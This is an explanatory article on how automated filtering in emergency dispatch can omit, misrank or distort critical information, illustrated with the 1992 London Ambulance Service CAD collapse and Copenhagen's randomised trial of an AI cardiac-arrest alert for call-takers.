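# Automated Data Selection for Emergency Responders: How Critical Information Gets Hidden or Distorted

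## How automated selection stands between the data and the responder

Automated data selection in emergency response is the use of software to decide which information reaches police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews, in what order and in what form. The software may sort emergency calls, turn speech into text, flag certain words, search camera footage, compare number plates with a list of wanted vehicles, or shorten a long incident log to a few lines. Each step is a filter, whether it is a rule that puts the newest message at the top of a screen or a neural network that looks for guns in video. Responders see what the filters pass on and usually have to act on it within minutes.

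Most of these tools are in call centres and police control rooms. *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists call triage, translation, live transcription with keyword alerts, wildfire sensors and gunshot detection among the uses in US centres. Adoption is uneven. In a 2025 survey reported by the trade outlet Police1, only 4% of centres used automated call screening, while 79% had the same staff answering emergency and non-emergency calls. Carbyne, which sells such screening, took part in the survey. Where centres have adopted the tools, the software handles a good part of the calls. *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, credits them with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40% at a Colorado centre and by 36% on average in Monterey County,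 California.

### Why an unfiltered feed also hides things

Call-takers answer emergency calls and dispatchers send the crews, though in many centres one person does both. Both use computer-aided dispatch (CAD), software for logging calls, setting priorities and assigning crews. *Voices of First Responders* (Steves, Theofanos and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US standards institute NIST, includes interviews with 30 people from such centres, conducted before most of the current AI tools arrived. Dispatchers at one centre had six monitors each, and the fire desk had eight. Staff at another watched more than 70 security cameras along with plate readers and a vehicle-tracking program. Another interviewee described having "nothing but chatter in my ear from four different radio channels" during a major incident.

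Nobody reads all of this data, and a crew driving to the scene can read almost none of it. CJTTEC's *Real-Time Crime Centers*, a technology brief from an American centre that evaluates police equipment, warns that staff who must search video, gunshot records and phone transcripts for every case may overlook or lose key information. Disasters make the problem worse. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that a single drone team can return with 350 gigabytes of images.

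A plain queue can bury urgent information even without clever software. Karl Fasold, who directs the New Orleans 911 centre, says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls* that each car accident brings 20 or more calls. Suppose 20 such calls arrive together, five call-takers each need a minute per call, and someone then rings about a heart attack. That caller waits four minutes. Alex Dizengof, a co-founder of Carbyne, makes the same complaint about traditional systems in Governing. He has a product to sell, but the arithmetic supports him. Answering calls in order of arrival also ranks them, without regard to urgency. In practice, the choice is therefore between filters, which are best compared by what each one hides.

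### One incident, from the call to the crew

In this section's example, two vehicles collide at a city junction at night. One driver is hurt and the other drives away in a red truck. Few cities will run every tool described below, but each is in use or on the market.

The first selection happens before a person answers the call. New Orleans has used a voice system to screen for repeat crash calls since autumn 2023, according to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) by OPCD, the city's 911 agency. The system takes a call only when staff have already logged the crash and notified responders, every operator is busy, and the call comes from within 200 metres of the crash. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that accident. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, sends the call back to the queue for a human. A caller who says "yes" hears that 911 knows about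 the crash, that people involved or with further information should stay on the line, and that others may hang up. The agency told Fox News that the system cannot end the call, send a crew or judge how urgent the matter is.

NTIA's undated fact sheet *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* describes software that would filter emergency calls by location. After a building collapse, the software would find the area producing the most calls and send callers there to a recorded message with safety and evacuation instructions, while callers elsewhere would reach a person. The people most likely to be trapped would be inside that area, and the fact sheet mentions no way for them to get past the recording.

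Once a call-taker picks up, software helps shape the conversation. Steves and colleagues found that most centres use a program that prompts the next question based on the last answer. One interviewee worked from 33 "cards", each with its own questions, and another explained that choosing an answer clears the irrelevant cards from the screen. This saves time, but a fact that the chosen card doesn't ask about may never come up. Transcription and translation tools may also run during the call, with alerts when certain words occur.

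The call-taker selects information manually when typing a summary into CAD. Staff told the interviewers that they judge which details matter, listen for background noise, and put the caller's words into language that crews understand. Automated steps then build on the typed text. Motorola Solutions' product page *Dispatcher Assist Suite* advertises AI that scans the incident comments, picks out people and vehicles, and searches records for them. If the call-taker mistypes the plate of the red truck, the search may return a stranger's record.

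Meanwhile, a real-time crime centre may join in. This police unit brings cameras, plate readers, drones and databases together in one room to support officers while a call is still live. StateTech's *How Real-Time Crime Centers Help Police Respond Faster and Solve More Cases* (2026), whose account includes the centre in Norfolk, Virginia, describes how analysts search databases and footage so that officers in the field don't have to. The analysts use filters too. CJTTEC gives the example of video analytics that reduce hours of city footage to the clips showing red trucks in a chosen period. These may miss a red truck that looks brown under sodium street lights. Capacity also limits which cases get a centre's help. In one study period, the Miami centre assisted with 648 of 24,059 violent crimes, or about 3%.

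Finally, the information reaches the crew as a CAD message on the vehicle's screen, a photograph on a phone or a voice on the radio. Live alerts from plate readers and gunshot detectors can go straight to patrol officers, which saves time but means no analyst checks them first. Crime centre staff also receive the alerts and can add what nearby cameras show, but by then the officers may already have acted.

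### Omission, misranking and distortion

A filter can fail at any of these points in three ways, and the same collision supplies an invented example of each.

An *omission* occurs when a critical item never reaches the person who needs it. For example, a passing motorist sees a crash throw a passenger into the bushes. She calls 911, confirms to the automated screening that she is calling about the known crash, assumes the operators have heard about the passenger, and hangs up. The ambulance crew treats the driver and does not search the bushes. The screening worked as designed, but it relied on the caller to know whether her information was new, which she had no way of knowing.

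In a *misranking*, the system shows an item too low in a list or too late. For example, a caller reports leaking fuel, but the note stays below 15 routine updates on the fire crew's screen until after they have parked the engine beside the leak. The information was available the whole time, which may look reassuring in a later inquiry, but it didn't help the crew.

In a *distortion*, the item arrives with its content changed or its context missing. For example, an automatic transcript turns "he's not breathing" into "he's breathing", or a record search on the truck returns an undated weapons warning about an owner who sold the vehicle six years ago. Video can also lose its context. Police1's *The always-on video era*, an opinion article by two police consultants, argues that the first clip AI brings up can become "the story" while the events that explain it are elsewhere in the footage. The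 consultants base this on experience and cite no test of it.

### Why false alarms come to light and omissions do not

Omissions are harder to detect than false alarms. An officer who responds to a sensor's report of gunfire and finds a car backfiring has witnessed the error and knows when and where it happened. If a filter drops a critical call, nobody is sent to check, and the dispatcher's screen looks the same as if the call had never come in. Only another source can reveal the omission, such as a second caller, a body camera, a relative's complaint or a coroner.

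Monterey County's 911 director says in the NTIA fact sheet that the AI system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them without a call-taker, as non-emergency or general enquiries. If it had misjudged one in a thousand of those, about three people with an emergency would have failed to reach a human that month. The published figures give no evidence of such errors, but they can't rule them out, because the 2,920 includes every call the software closed, whether or not it was right to do so.

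The New Orleans agency told Fox News that it reviewed every call the system handled in its first three months and found no false positives or false negatives. That is better evidence than most centres have published, though it comes from the operator and covers only those three months. Even more careful listening would not catch every error. A recording of the passing driver's call includes her "yes" and the click of the line, but nothing about the passenger in the bushes, because she never mentioned him. Finding such errors requires an independent record of what happened at the scene, known as ground truth, and methods that estimate misses from a sample.

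Staff deal with false alarms every shift and complain about them, but hardly anyone complains about an alert that never came. An agency that adjusts its filter using only staff feedback will therefore tend to reduce the number of alerts, and each reduction will seem like an improvement.

### Recall, precision and the threshold

Three measures describe how a filter performs against ground truth. *Recall*, or sensitivity in medical papers, is the share of truly critical items that the filter passes on. *Specificity* is the share of non-critical items that it holds back. *Precision*, or positive predictive value in medical papers, is the share of passed-on items that are truly critical.

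Suppose that 1,000 items reach a control room in an hour and 5 of them are critical. The filter has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 98%, both of which seem high. On average, it passes on 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 critical items and 2% of the other 995, or about 20. The dispatcher therefore sees about 24 items, and the filter's precision, the share of those items that are critical, is 4.5 ÷ 24.4, or about 18%.

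If each miss is independent of the others, the filter has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of catching all five critical items and about a 41% chance of hiding at least one. Real misses often cluster because one cause, such as heavy rain on a microphone or an unfamiliar accent, affects several items at once. Clustering concentrates the misses in fewer hours, with more in each, but the average stays at one missed item every two hours, or six over the 12-hour shift that is common in American centres.

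Most filters score each item and pass on those above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. If the scores of routine items form a bell curve and those of critical items form another of the same width, centred 3.34 standard deviations higher, the curves overlap and no threshold cleanly separates routine items from critical ones. Under this assumption, the filter in the example has its threshold about 2.05 standard deviations above the routine centre. Moving the threshold changes the results for the hour as follows.

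| Threshold | Recall | Specificity | Items shown | Precision | Chance that at least one critical item is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (1.28) | 98% | 90% | about 104 | 5% | 10% |
| As above (2.05) | 90% | 98% | about 24 | 18% | 41% |
| Higher (2.81) | 70% | 99.75% | about 6 | 58% | 83% |

The software is equally good in all three rows; only the setting differs. Settings that produce fewer false alarms also hide more emergencies. To reduce both errors at once, a developer has to move the two curves further apart, which takes better sensors, data or models.

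Pettet, Baxter and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response*, give a practical example of the low setting. A centre that raised an alert for every report on a crowdsourcing app such as Waze would detect many or most real road incidents, but it would waste crews if it sent one to every alert. Their own detection method balances accuracy against how precisely it locates incidents in space and time. On data from Nashville, it detected more than 40% of incidents earlier than traditional reporting did.

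A single summary score can hide the choice. Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly, is nearly useless when critical items are rare. In the example, a filter that never showed anything would be 99.5% accurate. Researchers often prefer the F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). From the top row of the table to the bottom, F1 is 0.09, 0.31 and 0.64. The setting with the highest F1 hides a critical item in five hours out of six. Pettet and colleagues found a related problem when they used forecasts of where road accidents would happen to position responders for simulated incidents. The models with the best statistical scores cut response times less than models with worse scores.

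Precision also depends on how common critical items are, so the precision measured in a test does not carry over to a control room. If 50 of the 1,000 items were critical instead of 5, the same filter would have a precision of about 70%. When several filters run in sequence, as they do between the junction and the ambulance, their recalls multiply. Four filters that each pass 95% of critical items would together pass about 81%, again assuming independent misses.

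The amount of error responders can tolerate depends on the task. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that the researcher Thomas Manzini, in exercises with emergency managers in Florida, found them open to damage assessments that were 50% accurate if they arrived within a day. That accuracy may be acceptable for a first map of damaged buildings, since crews will inspect them later, but it would be too low for deciding which emergency calls a human hears.

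### What a person in the loop can and cannot recover

Agencies usually respond to concerns about filter errors by pointing to a human in the loop, a person who must review or confirm the output before anyone acts on it. The protection this gives depends on that person's *situational awareness*, meaning their understanding of what is happening around an incident, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Crime centres exist largely to improve situational awareness. A filter improves it by bringing relevant facts forward, but reduces it when the information on the screen looks complete and is not.

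*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what a system shows and stop looking for what it leaves out. It has a rational basis, since a dispatcher whose tool has been right all month has little reason to use scarce minutes checking it. Experiments on how much people rely on filtered information measure this effect under time pressure.

*Alert fatigue*, in which people respond less and less to alerts after many false ones, reduces the gains from a lower threshold. If it leads a dispatcher to act on only 80% of true alerts, a filter with 98% recall has an effective recall of about 78%. An interviewee in the study by Steves and colleagues hated medical alarm calls and estimated that only 2% were genuine. That is one person's estimate, but if it is right, staff handle 49 false calls for each real one. CJTTEC reports that the crime centre in Columbus, Georgia, limits its radio messages so that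 officers do not become desensitised to them. Responders seem aware of the danger. NIST surveyed 7,182 responders to draw up guidelines, and one of these, according to Security Magazine's *America's 1st Responders Give NIST a Communications Tech Wish List*, is that new technology should not distract users from their main task.

A person can be involved in three ways, which give them very different powers. They may confirm an alert, such as by deciding whether a flagged sound was gunfire before officers respond. They may review a ranked list, as the analyst does with the clips of red trucks. Or they may have access to the raw feed, which contains the original calls, video or sensor readings before any software has selected from them.

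A person who confirms alerts can raise precision by rejecting false ones. They cannot raise recall, and may lower it if they are tired and reject a true alert. Reviewing a ranked list allows a little more, since a patient analyst may spot an item that the software ranked too low. But in both arrangements, even a careful reviewer cannot find an item that the filter never passed on.

Access to the raw feed is the only one of the three that can recover an omission. In Mesa, Arizona, police crime centre staff can listen to 911 calls live instead of waiting for a dispatcher to relay the details, according to CJTTEC. In Modesto, California, integration software put cameras, plate readers and calls on one screen, which could be overwhelming, and added a six-second delay each time an operator adjusted a camera. Staff who knew where the cameras were found it faster to switch between the separate systems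 by hand. Access to the raw feed helps only if somebody has the time and a reason to look, and shortage of time is why the centre bought the filter. It also has to come early enough to help. New Orleans keeps the audio of every screened call for detectives, who may listen to it days after the ambulance has left.

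## London Ambulance Service, 1992: warnings that scrolled off the screen

At 7am on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service stopped using paper records in its control room, so staff had only what a new computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system showed on their screens. By the following afternoon, the service was printing calls on paper again. During that time, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, calls disappeared, several ambulances arrived at the same incident and other patients waited hours for one.

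The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), written by the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former industrial conciliator. The authority had commissioned the inquiry and also oversaw the ambulance service, but the team criticised the authority for accepting bland assurances when it should have ordered an independent review.

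### From a conveyor belt to automatic allocation

The service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. In the old control room, a call-taker wrote the details on a form, found the location in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. A colleague collected the forms, looked for duplicates and passed each one to the allocator for the north-east, north-west or south of the city. The allocator chose an ambulance using an "activation box", which held a form for each vehicle recording its status and position. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station, or a radio operator called the crew. National standards allowed three minutes for the whole process. It was slow, and spotting duplicates depended on staff memory.

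The new system was meant to do nearly all of this. No other emergency service in Britain had automated so much. Call-takers would type the details into a computer, which would look up the address. A radio system would track the ambulances, and crews would press buttons on a terminal in the vehicle to report their progress on a job. The software would use this information to find the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it without involving an allocator. In simple cases, a crew might get its instructions in under a minute.

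The software therefore controlled which ambulances staff saw as available. It also controlled how they learned of problems, through *exception messages*. The system generated one when events did not match its records, for example when a crew took a different vehicle from the one allocated. Staff known as exception rectifiers had to resolve each message by hand.

The dispatch system needed near-perfect records of each ambulance's position and status. The service had used parts of the system since January 1992 and had months of evidence that its records were not that good. Radio blackspots and congestion at shift changes delayed or lost status reports. An error in a formula made the software fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet. An ambulance's terminal sometimes showed the crew as free while the control room's screen showed a different status. Staff coped because they had printed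 copies of the calls, sat beside the radio operators and could override the computer's choice of ambulance.

### 26 and 27 October, step by step

The inquiry found that the software had not changed in any relevant way in the weeks before the failure, but managers had changed how staff worked with it. They took away the paper and the activation boxes, separated the allocators from the radio operators and exception rectifiers, merged the three divisions into one London-wide operation, and told staff to use only the ambulances that the computer proposed. The software received the same faulty data as before, but staff had lost most of their means of correcting it.

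Early in the morning there were few incidents and the control room staff kept up. As incidents increased, the computer had the wrong position or status for more and more ambulances. It sent several vehicles to one incident, or passed over a nearby ambulance for one further away. It also had fewer vehicles to offer, so its searches covered longer distances and took longer. When an allocator clicked on an ambulance to try to reach the crew, nobody else could assign it. One allocator reportedly assigned ambulances without sending them.

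Meanwhile the lists on the screens filled up. If a crew's status reports were missing or out of order, an incident that already had an ambulance went back on the list of calls awaiting attention. Exception messages arrived faster than staff could clear them, and uncleared messages generated more. The long queues slowed the computer, so staff took even longer to clear them. New entries pushed older ones off the top of the screen, where staff could easily miss them. At one stage the two-line summaries of waiting incidents moved so fast that allocators lost time trying to keep them in view.

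Patients who had waited too long rang back to ask where the ambulance was. The service had too few call-takers for the extra calls, and average ringing times peaked at around ten minutes on 26 October. People reporting new emergencies waited in the same queue as people asking about old ones. Crews arrived late, sometimes found another ambulance already there, and faced an angry public. The inquiry thought the crews' frustration may have led some to press buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which would have put new errors into the records.

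Two attempts to relieve the pressure seem to have made things worse. Someone cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computer, which probably left more incidents with no ambulance. Managers had also told staff to keep voice radio to a minimum. More of the computer's instructions then reached the crews' terminals, but without conversation nobody corrected the wrong ones.

### Why the queue fed itself

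Virginia Bottomley, the Health Secretary, told Parliament on 28 October that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the breakdown (Hansard, 1992). Ambulance managers also said the two days had been unusually busy. The inquiry checked the figures and disagreed. The failure itself had caused most of the extra load. On both days ambulances carried fewer patients than the October average, and the number of calls was only 6% above average after adjusting for the excess of repeat calls.

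A simple illustrative model shows how this can happen. Suppose there are *Q* uncleared exception messages. Ordinary errors add *a* messages a minute, each uncleared message generates another *r* a minute, and staff clear *c* a minute, so the queue changes by *a* + *rQ* − *c* each minute. If staff can clear messages faster than ordinary errors add them, the queue has a tipping point at *Q* = (*c* − *a*) ÷ *r*. It shrinks below that point and grows above it, even if staff keep clearing *c* messages a minute.

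If 8 new messages arrive each minute, staff clear 10, and each waiting message generates another 0.05 a minute, the tipping point is a queue of 40. A queue of 30 clears itself. If a short surge lifts the queue to 60, it keeps growing afterwards and reaches 200 about 42 minutes later. Adding enough staff early on to clear 12 a minute would raise the tipping point to 80, and the queue of 60 would begin to fall. London's position was worse than the model's because the computer slowed as the queue grew, which reduced *c*.

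The screen made this more dangerous because it could show only part of a long queue. If it had room for 20 messages, a queue of 200 would leave 180 out of sight. Nobody would notice the fault in a quiet hour or a light test, when every message fit on the screen. The system also did not sort exception messages by importance, so one that pointed to a patient with no ambulance appeared no higher than one about a crew pressing the wrong button. New messages pushed the oldest off the top of the screen first, and some of those would have concerned the people who had waited longest. Although the computer still held these messages, ranking them badly had in practice the same effect as omitting them.

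According to the inquiry, the computer did not break down in a technical sense on these two days. Its responses were at times unacceptably slow, but overall "the system did what it had been designed to do".

### Testing, training and the missing overview

The service and its main contractor, a small software company called Systems Options, tried to test the whole system in January 1992, but the software was incomplete. After that, they tested only individual components. The inquiry accepted that radio failures are hard to simulate, but said testers could have included a realistic number of them in an automated test. It found no evidence that anyone had. Such a test might have filled the exception queue when no patient was waiting for an ambulance.

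On launch day, 81 reported problems were still open. Two were serious enough, by the service's own definitions, that the system would not function in live use until they were fixed. One affected how multiple incident reports appeared on the screen, and the other made the software misread vehicle status.

Staff had received much of their training well before the original launch date of January 1992. By October they had forgotten some of it, and programmers had kept changing the software. Control-room staff and ambulance crews had trained separately. Joint sessions might have shown crews how a missed button press affected the control room. Managers constantly blamed crews for misusing the system on purpose. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this, and concluded from circumstantial evidence that it could have been at most one of many causes. Regardless of intent, a dispatch system has to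 keep working when crews miss button presses, because a crew treating a dying patient may not have a hand free.

Some screens also took several seconds to fill, so staff opened every screen they might need at the start of a shift and switched between them. This used up the computers' memory, slowed them further and cluttered the display.

The inquiry thought that staff would arguably have missed fewer messages in a paper-based room. A paper form stays on the desk until somebody moves it, and anyone walking past can see a growing pile. The activation boxes gave allocators a similar view of the fleet. The new layout also removed a less formal safeguard, because staff no longer sat near the colleagues they had been solving problems with for months.

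### Going back to paper

On the afternoon of 27 October the service returned to the mixed method it had used before the launch. Staff typed calls into the computer, printed them, contacted the station nearest the incident to find the best vehicle, and used the computer to send the instruction. They could again clear up misunderstandings by voice radio. The method worked reasonably well for a week on the same equipment, which supports the inquiry's view that known faults led to a collapse because people could no longer correct for them. But managers also put more call-takers on each shift, which may explain part of the improvement.

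The stoppage on 4 November had a different cause. Three weeks earlier a programmer had mistakenly left in code that took a little of the server's memory each time the system sent an ambulance and never released it. Shortly after 2am the memory ran out and the system locked up. The backup server did not take over because Systems Options had set it up only for the paperless version. Staff listened to the call tapes, which did not depend on the dispatch software, to make sure they had accounted for every call, then switched to paper, telephone and voice radio. The night was quiet and there was little disruption.

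Full manual working was still awkward. McGrath's *The Golden Circle*, a study based on interviews and about 50 hours of observation in the control room, reports that the service had removed the conveyor belts to make way for the computer system, so it had to employ people to carry the forms across the room.

### What the inquiry concluded about deaths

Press reports linked the breakdown to as many as 20 deaths, and a health workers' union said the computer had "directly led to patients dying". Shortly before the inquiry team published its findings, The Independent reported that it was expected to note that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since October.

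The published conclusion was much more limited. The inquiry stated that only a coroner's court could determine whether a late ambulance had caused a death. Coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991, almost a year before the launch, and had not blamed the service for a death in any of them. The inquiry team asked the media to make this clear.

The inquiry did not rule out that the delays had harmed patients. Its report does not compare patients' survival on those two days with survival on other days, which could have shown harm spread across many cases. The claim of 20 deaths is therefore unproven, and there is no established figure to replace it.

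### What the later systems did differently

The inquiry still wanted automation, but in stages. It recommended starting with call-taking and address look-up, and printing each incident for a human allocator. Later versions could show allocators the position and status of ambulances on a second screen. The computer might eventually propose an ambulance, but only as a suggestion until staff had complete confidence in its choices.

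For the next few years the service relied on paper, which was also risky. McGrath recounts that Nasima Begum, an 11-year-old with a kidney condition, died in June 1994 after waiting 53 minutes for an ambulance. A second official inquiry found weak management, badly distributed staff and almost no modern technology.

The replacement, CTAK, went live in January and February 1996. It recorded calls and looked up addresses, but left the choice of ambulance to human allocators. The service built it in-house, and control-room staff tried out prototypes and asked for changes. *The turnaround of the London Ambulance Service Computer-Aided Despatch system (LASCAD)* (Fitzgerald and Russo, 2005) describes it as much more successful than its predecessor.

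Response times improved. According to McGrath, ambulances reached an average of 16% of patients within 8 minutes in 1995 and 36% in the last quarter of 1996. The share they reached within 14 minutes rose from 74% to 91%. The improvement wasn't all due to the software, since the service also received extra money and planned new rosters and a redistribution of crews during the same period.

CTAK's replacement, CommandPoint, also had a difficult start. Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012) reports that the service tried to switch to it in June 2011, but had so many problems that the control room went back to paper and then to CTAK. The service tested CommandPoint on real emergency calls three times before switching fully at 3am on 28 March 2012.

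## Copenhagen: cardiac arrest alerts for emergency call-takers

Copenhagen's ambulance service ran a randomised trial of an AI tool that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. From September 2018 to December 2019, call-takers saw the tool's alerts on about half of the flagged calls in the trial, while the tool hid its alerts on the rest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reported that the tool detected more arrests than the call-takers did, but that showing them its alerts made no clear difference to how many they recognised.

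In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating, and the patient's survival depends on somebody starting cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) within minutes. That person is often the caller, who may not realise what has happened, so the call-taker has to recognise the arrest by phone and explain how to do chest compressions. In Copenhagen, 70% of call-takers are nurses and 30% are paramedics. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* (2025) explains that these call-takers, termed "medical dispatchers" in the trial, assess calls, while separate technical dispatchers handle the vehicles.

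The call-taker still hears the whole conversation when using the tool, so this arrangement should be among the safest.

### From a phone call to an alert

The project began in early 2016, according to *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a slide presentation from the region's emergency medical service, Den Præhospitale Virksomhed. The service had just analysed 1,300 calls about cardiac arrests to find out what the unrecognised ones had in common. Corti, a new Danish company, had software that found patterns in speech. Of the region's roughly 1,300 arrests a year, callers recognised about 30%, and staff recognised about 73% of the rest. That left some 230 to 250 a year that nobody recognised before the ambulance arrived.

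*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes the model's two stages. A neural network turns the audio into text, and a classifier then predicts whether the text describes a cardiac arrest. During a live call, the software recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest every second, using everything said so far. If the probability passes a preset threshold, a conspicuous alert with no explanation appears on the call-taker's main screen.

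In an example from the slides, a call-taker asks whether a man is breathing, and a relative hesitantly says yes. About 40 seconds later, the relative says he is breathing differently, gasping for air with a sound like snoring. Two seconds after that, an alert puts the probability of a heart attack (the slide's term, though the tool looks for cardiac arrest) at over 90% and suggests starting chest compressions. People often gasp like this just after their heart stops, and callers easily mistake it for breathing.

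In early publicity, the World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) gave the software a recall of 95%, against about 73% for Copenhagen's call-takers. The software's recall was lower in a larger test on 108,607 calls, 918 of them about cardiac arrests. *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Blomberg and colleagues, gives 84.1% for the model and 72.5% for call-takers. The model was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54, but its precision was lower, at 20.9% against 33.0%.

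### The trial on live calls

During the trial, the software processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847, of which 5,242 met the entry rules. A random-number program assigned 2,581 of these to a group in which the call-taker saw the alert and 2,661 to a group in which the software recorded the alert but hid it. Call-takers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

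The researchers then checked the flagged calls against the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, which they treated as ground truth. They excluded 4,283 false alerts and about 300 other calls, such as repeat calls about the same patient and calls in which someone had already started CPR. This left 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged.

| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
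|---|---|---|
| Call-taker recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Call-taker started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time from start of call to alert | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |

The paper reports P = .15 for the difference in recognition, meaning that if the alerts had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. A standard two-sided test on the raw counts gives a weaker result, about 23%. The paper also gives the recognition rate for the group that saw alerts as 93.7% in one place, but 296 of 318 is 93.1%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion. The counts are compatible with anything from a drop in recognition of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

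The model itself performed much as it had on recordings. It identified 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among the calls it processed, while call-takers identified 77.5%. Of the calls the model flagged as arrests, 17.8% were confirmed, compared with 55.8% of those flagged by call-takers.

Recognising an arrest did not always lead to CPR instructions. With alerts showing, call-takers recognised 296 arrests but started instructions in only 206 calls. Some callers could not get to the patient, and more than a quarter of callers were health workers, who may not have needed instructions. Even perfect detection would not close this gap. The trial was not designed to measure survival.

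### Why correct alerts changed so little

One reason is that there was little room for improvement. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points, roughly the gap between the model and call-takers in the earlier test. But call-takers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests the model flagged, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points.

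The model mostly flagged patients whom call-takers would have recognised anyway. Call-takers missed about 250 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, but only 54 of these were among the 654 calls in the final analysis. In the rest, either the model also missed the arrest, or it flagged the call but the researchers left it out.

In 22 of the 54, the alert was on the screen and the call-taker still did not recognise the arrest. Low precision probably explains much of this, as each correct alert was accompanied by between four and five false ones. The volume was not overwhelming, since the whole centre received about five alerts a day. But because most were false and they were spread over every shift, an individual call-taker would rarely have seen one turn out to be correct.

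Call-takers had even less reason to trust an alert that contradicted their own judgement. In about two-thirds of the false alerts, they had already sent the full cardiac arrest response, presumably because the patient sounded very ill. In the other 1,519, counting both shown and hidden alerts, they had chosen a lesser response. If those cases count as disagreements with the model, along with the 54 arrests that the model flagged and the call-takers missed, the model was right in about 3% of disagreements (54 of 1,573).

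Blomberg and colleagues describe the problem as one of compliance and regret not training staff more. Training might have helped, but it would have meant persuading experienced nurses to follow alerts that were wrong about 28 times in 29 when the nurses disagreed with them. Following every alert might still have been worthwhile for patients. It would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968, or 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. A service with spare crews might accept that more readily than one with patients already waiting.

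The timing suggests that call-takers often continued with their own questions even when they ended up agreeing with the model. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared. Call-takers in the other group recognised it 22 seconds after the software hid the alert. If call-takers had accepted alerts on sight, the 20-second delay would have been close to zero.

Call-takers could not quickly check an alert because it did not show what had triggered it. Displaying the words that had raised the estimated probability of cardiac arrest, such as "it sounds like snoring", might have let a call-taker confirm the alert with one question. The trial did not test this. Explanations can also make a wrong alert more convincing, so a design that includes them would need its own trial.

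The trial may also have underestimated the effect of the alerts. The program randomised calls rather than staff, so the same people worked with and without alerts. If they learned from the alerts to listen more carefully for gasping, for example, they would have recognised more arrests in the comparison group too.

### What a blank screen could mean

The servers analysing the calls were too small for the job and repeatedly went down. The centre received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the software processed only about 75% of them. Unless an alert appeared, call-takers could not tell whether the model was running on a given call.

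A blank screen could therefore mean that the model had classified the call as not a cardiac arrest, that it had not yet processed enough of the call to detect one, that it had detected an arrest but the alert was hidden for the trial, or that the server was down and nothing was analysing the call. Call-takers could not tell an outage from a negative result, whereas allocators in London in 1992 could at least see that the list was moving too fast to read.

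The published recall of 85.0% covers only calls received while the model was running. Outages affected arrests and other calls at the same rate, so the 57,081 unprocessed calls probably included about 375 arrests. If those are counted as missed, the system detected about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the call-takers did.

If call-takers had known whether the model was running, they would also have known how much a blank screen meant. About 1 in 150 processed calls concerned an arrest, compared with about 1 in 1,000 of the processed calls that the model did not flag. A blank screen with the model running was therefore mildly reassuring, but not a reason to stop asking about breathing. During an outage, a blank screen gave no information, and the risk remained about 1 in 150.

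Hiding the model's status made sense in the trial because it kept call-takers from working out which group a call was in, but that reason doesn't apply in routine use. A status light would help if it showed whether text from the current call was reaching the classifier, since a server can be running and still receive no usable audio. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, recommend fallback procedures for system interruptions and incomplete audio.

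### Arrests that the model missed

The model failed to flag about 166 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests in the calls it processed. The trial could not measure how using the model affected those patients, because it included only calls the model had flagged. If call-takers became less watchful when no alert appeared, the trial would have missed any resulting harm.

This would be automation bias. A caller gives an unclear answer about breathing, no alert appears, and the call-taker moves on one question too soon. Even a small effect could outweigh the benefit of the alerts. If the 2.6-point difference in the trial was real and applied to every arrest the model flagged, call-takers would have recognised about 25 more arrests. That gain would disappear if the tool also caused them to miss 25 of the 166 arrests it did not flag.

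The trial's conditions would have discouraged such reliance anyway. Because of outages, hidden alerts and the model's misses, call-takers saw an alert in only about a third of real arrests, so they had little reason to treat a blank screen as reassurance. They would have more reason to do so in routine use, with reliable servers and every alert showing.

A different trial could measure how installing the tool affects a centre's recognition of cardiac arrests. Managers could switch the whole tool on or off at random for each shift, tell staff which it was, and compare what share of all registered arrests staff recognised in each group. This would include the arrests the model missed as well as those it flagged. The drawbacks are that the trial would need more calls and staff would know which group they were in.

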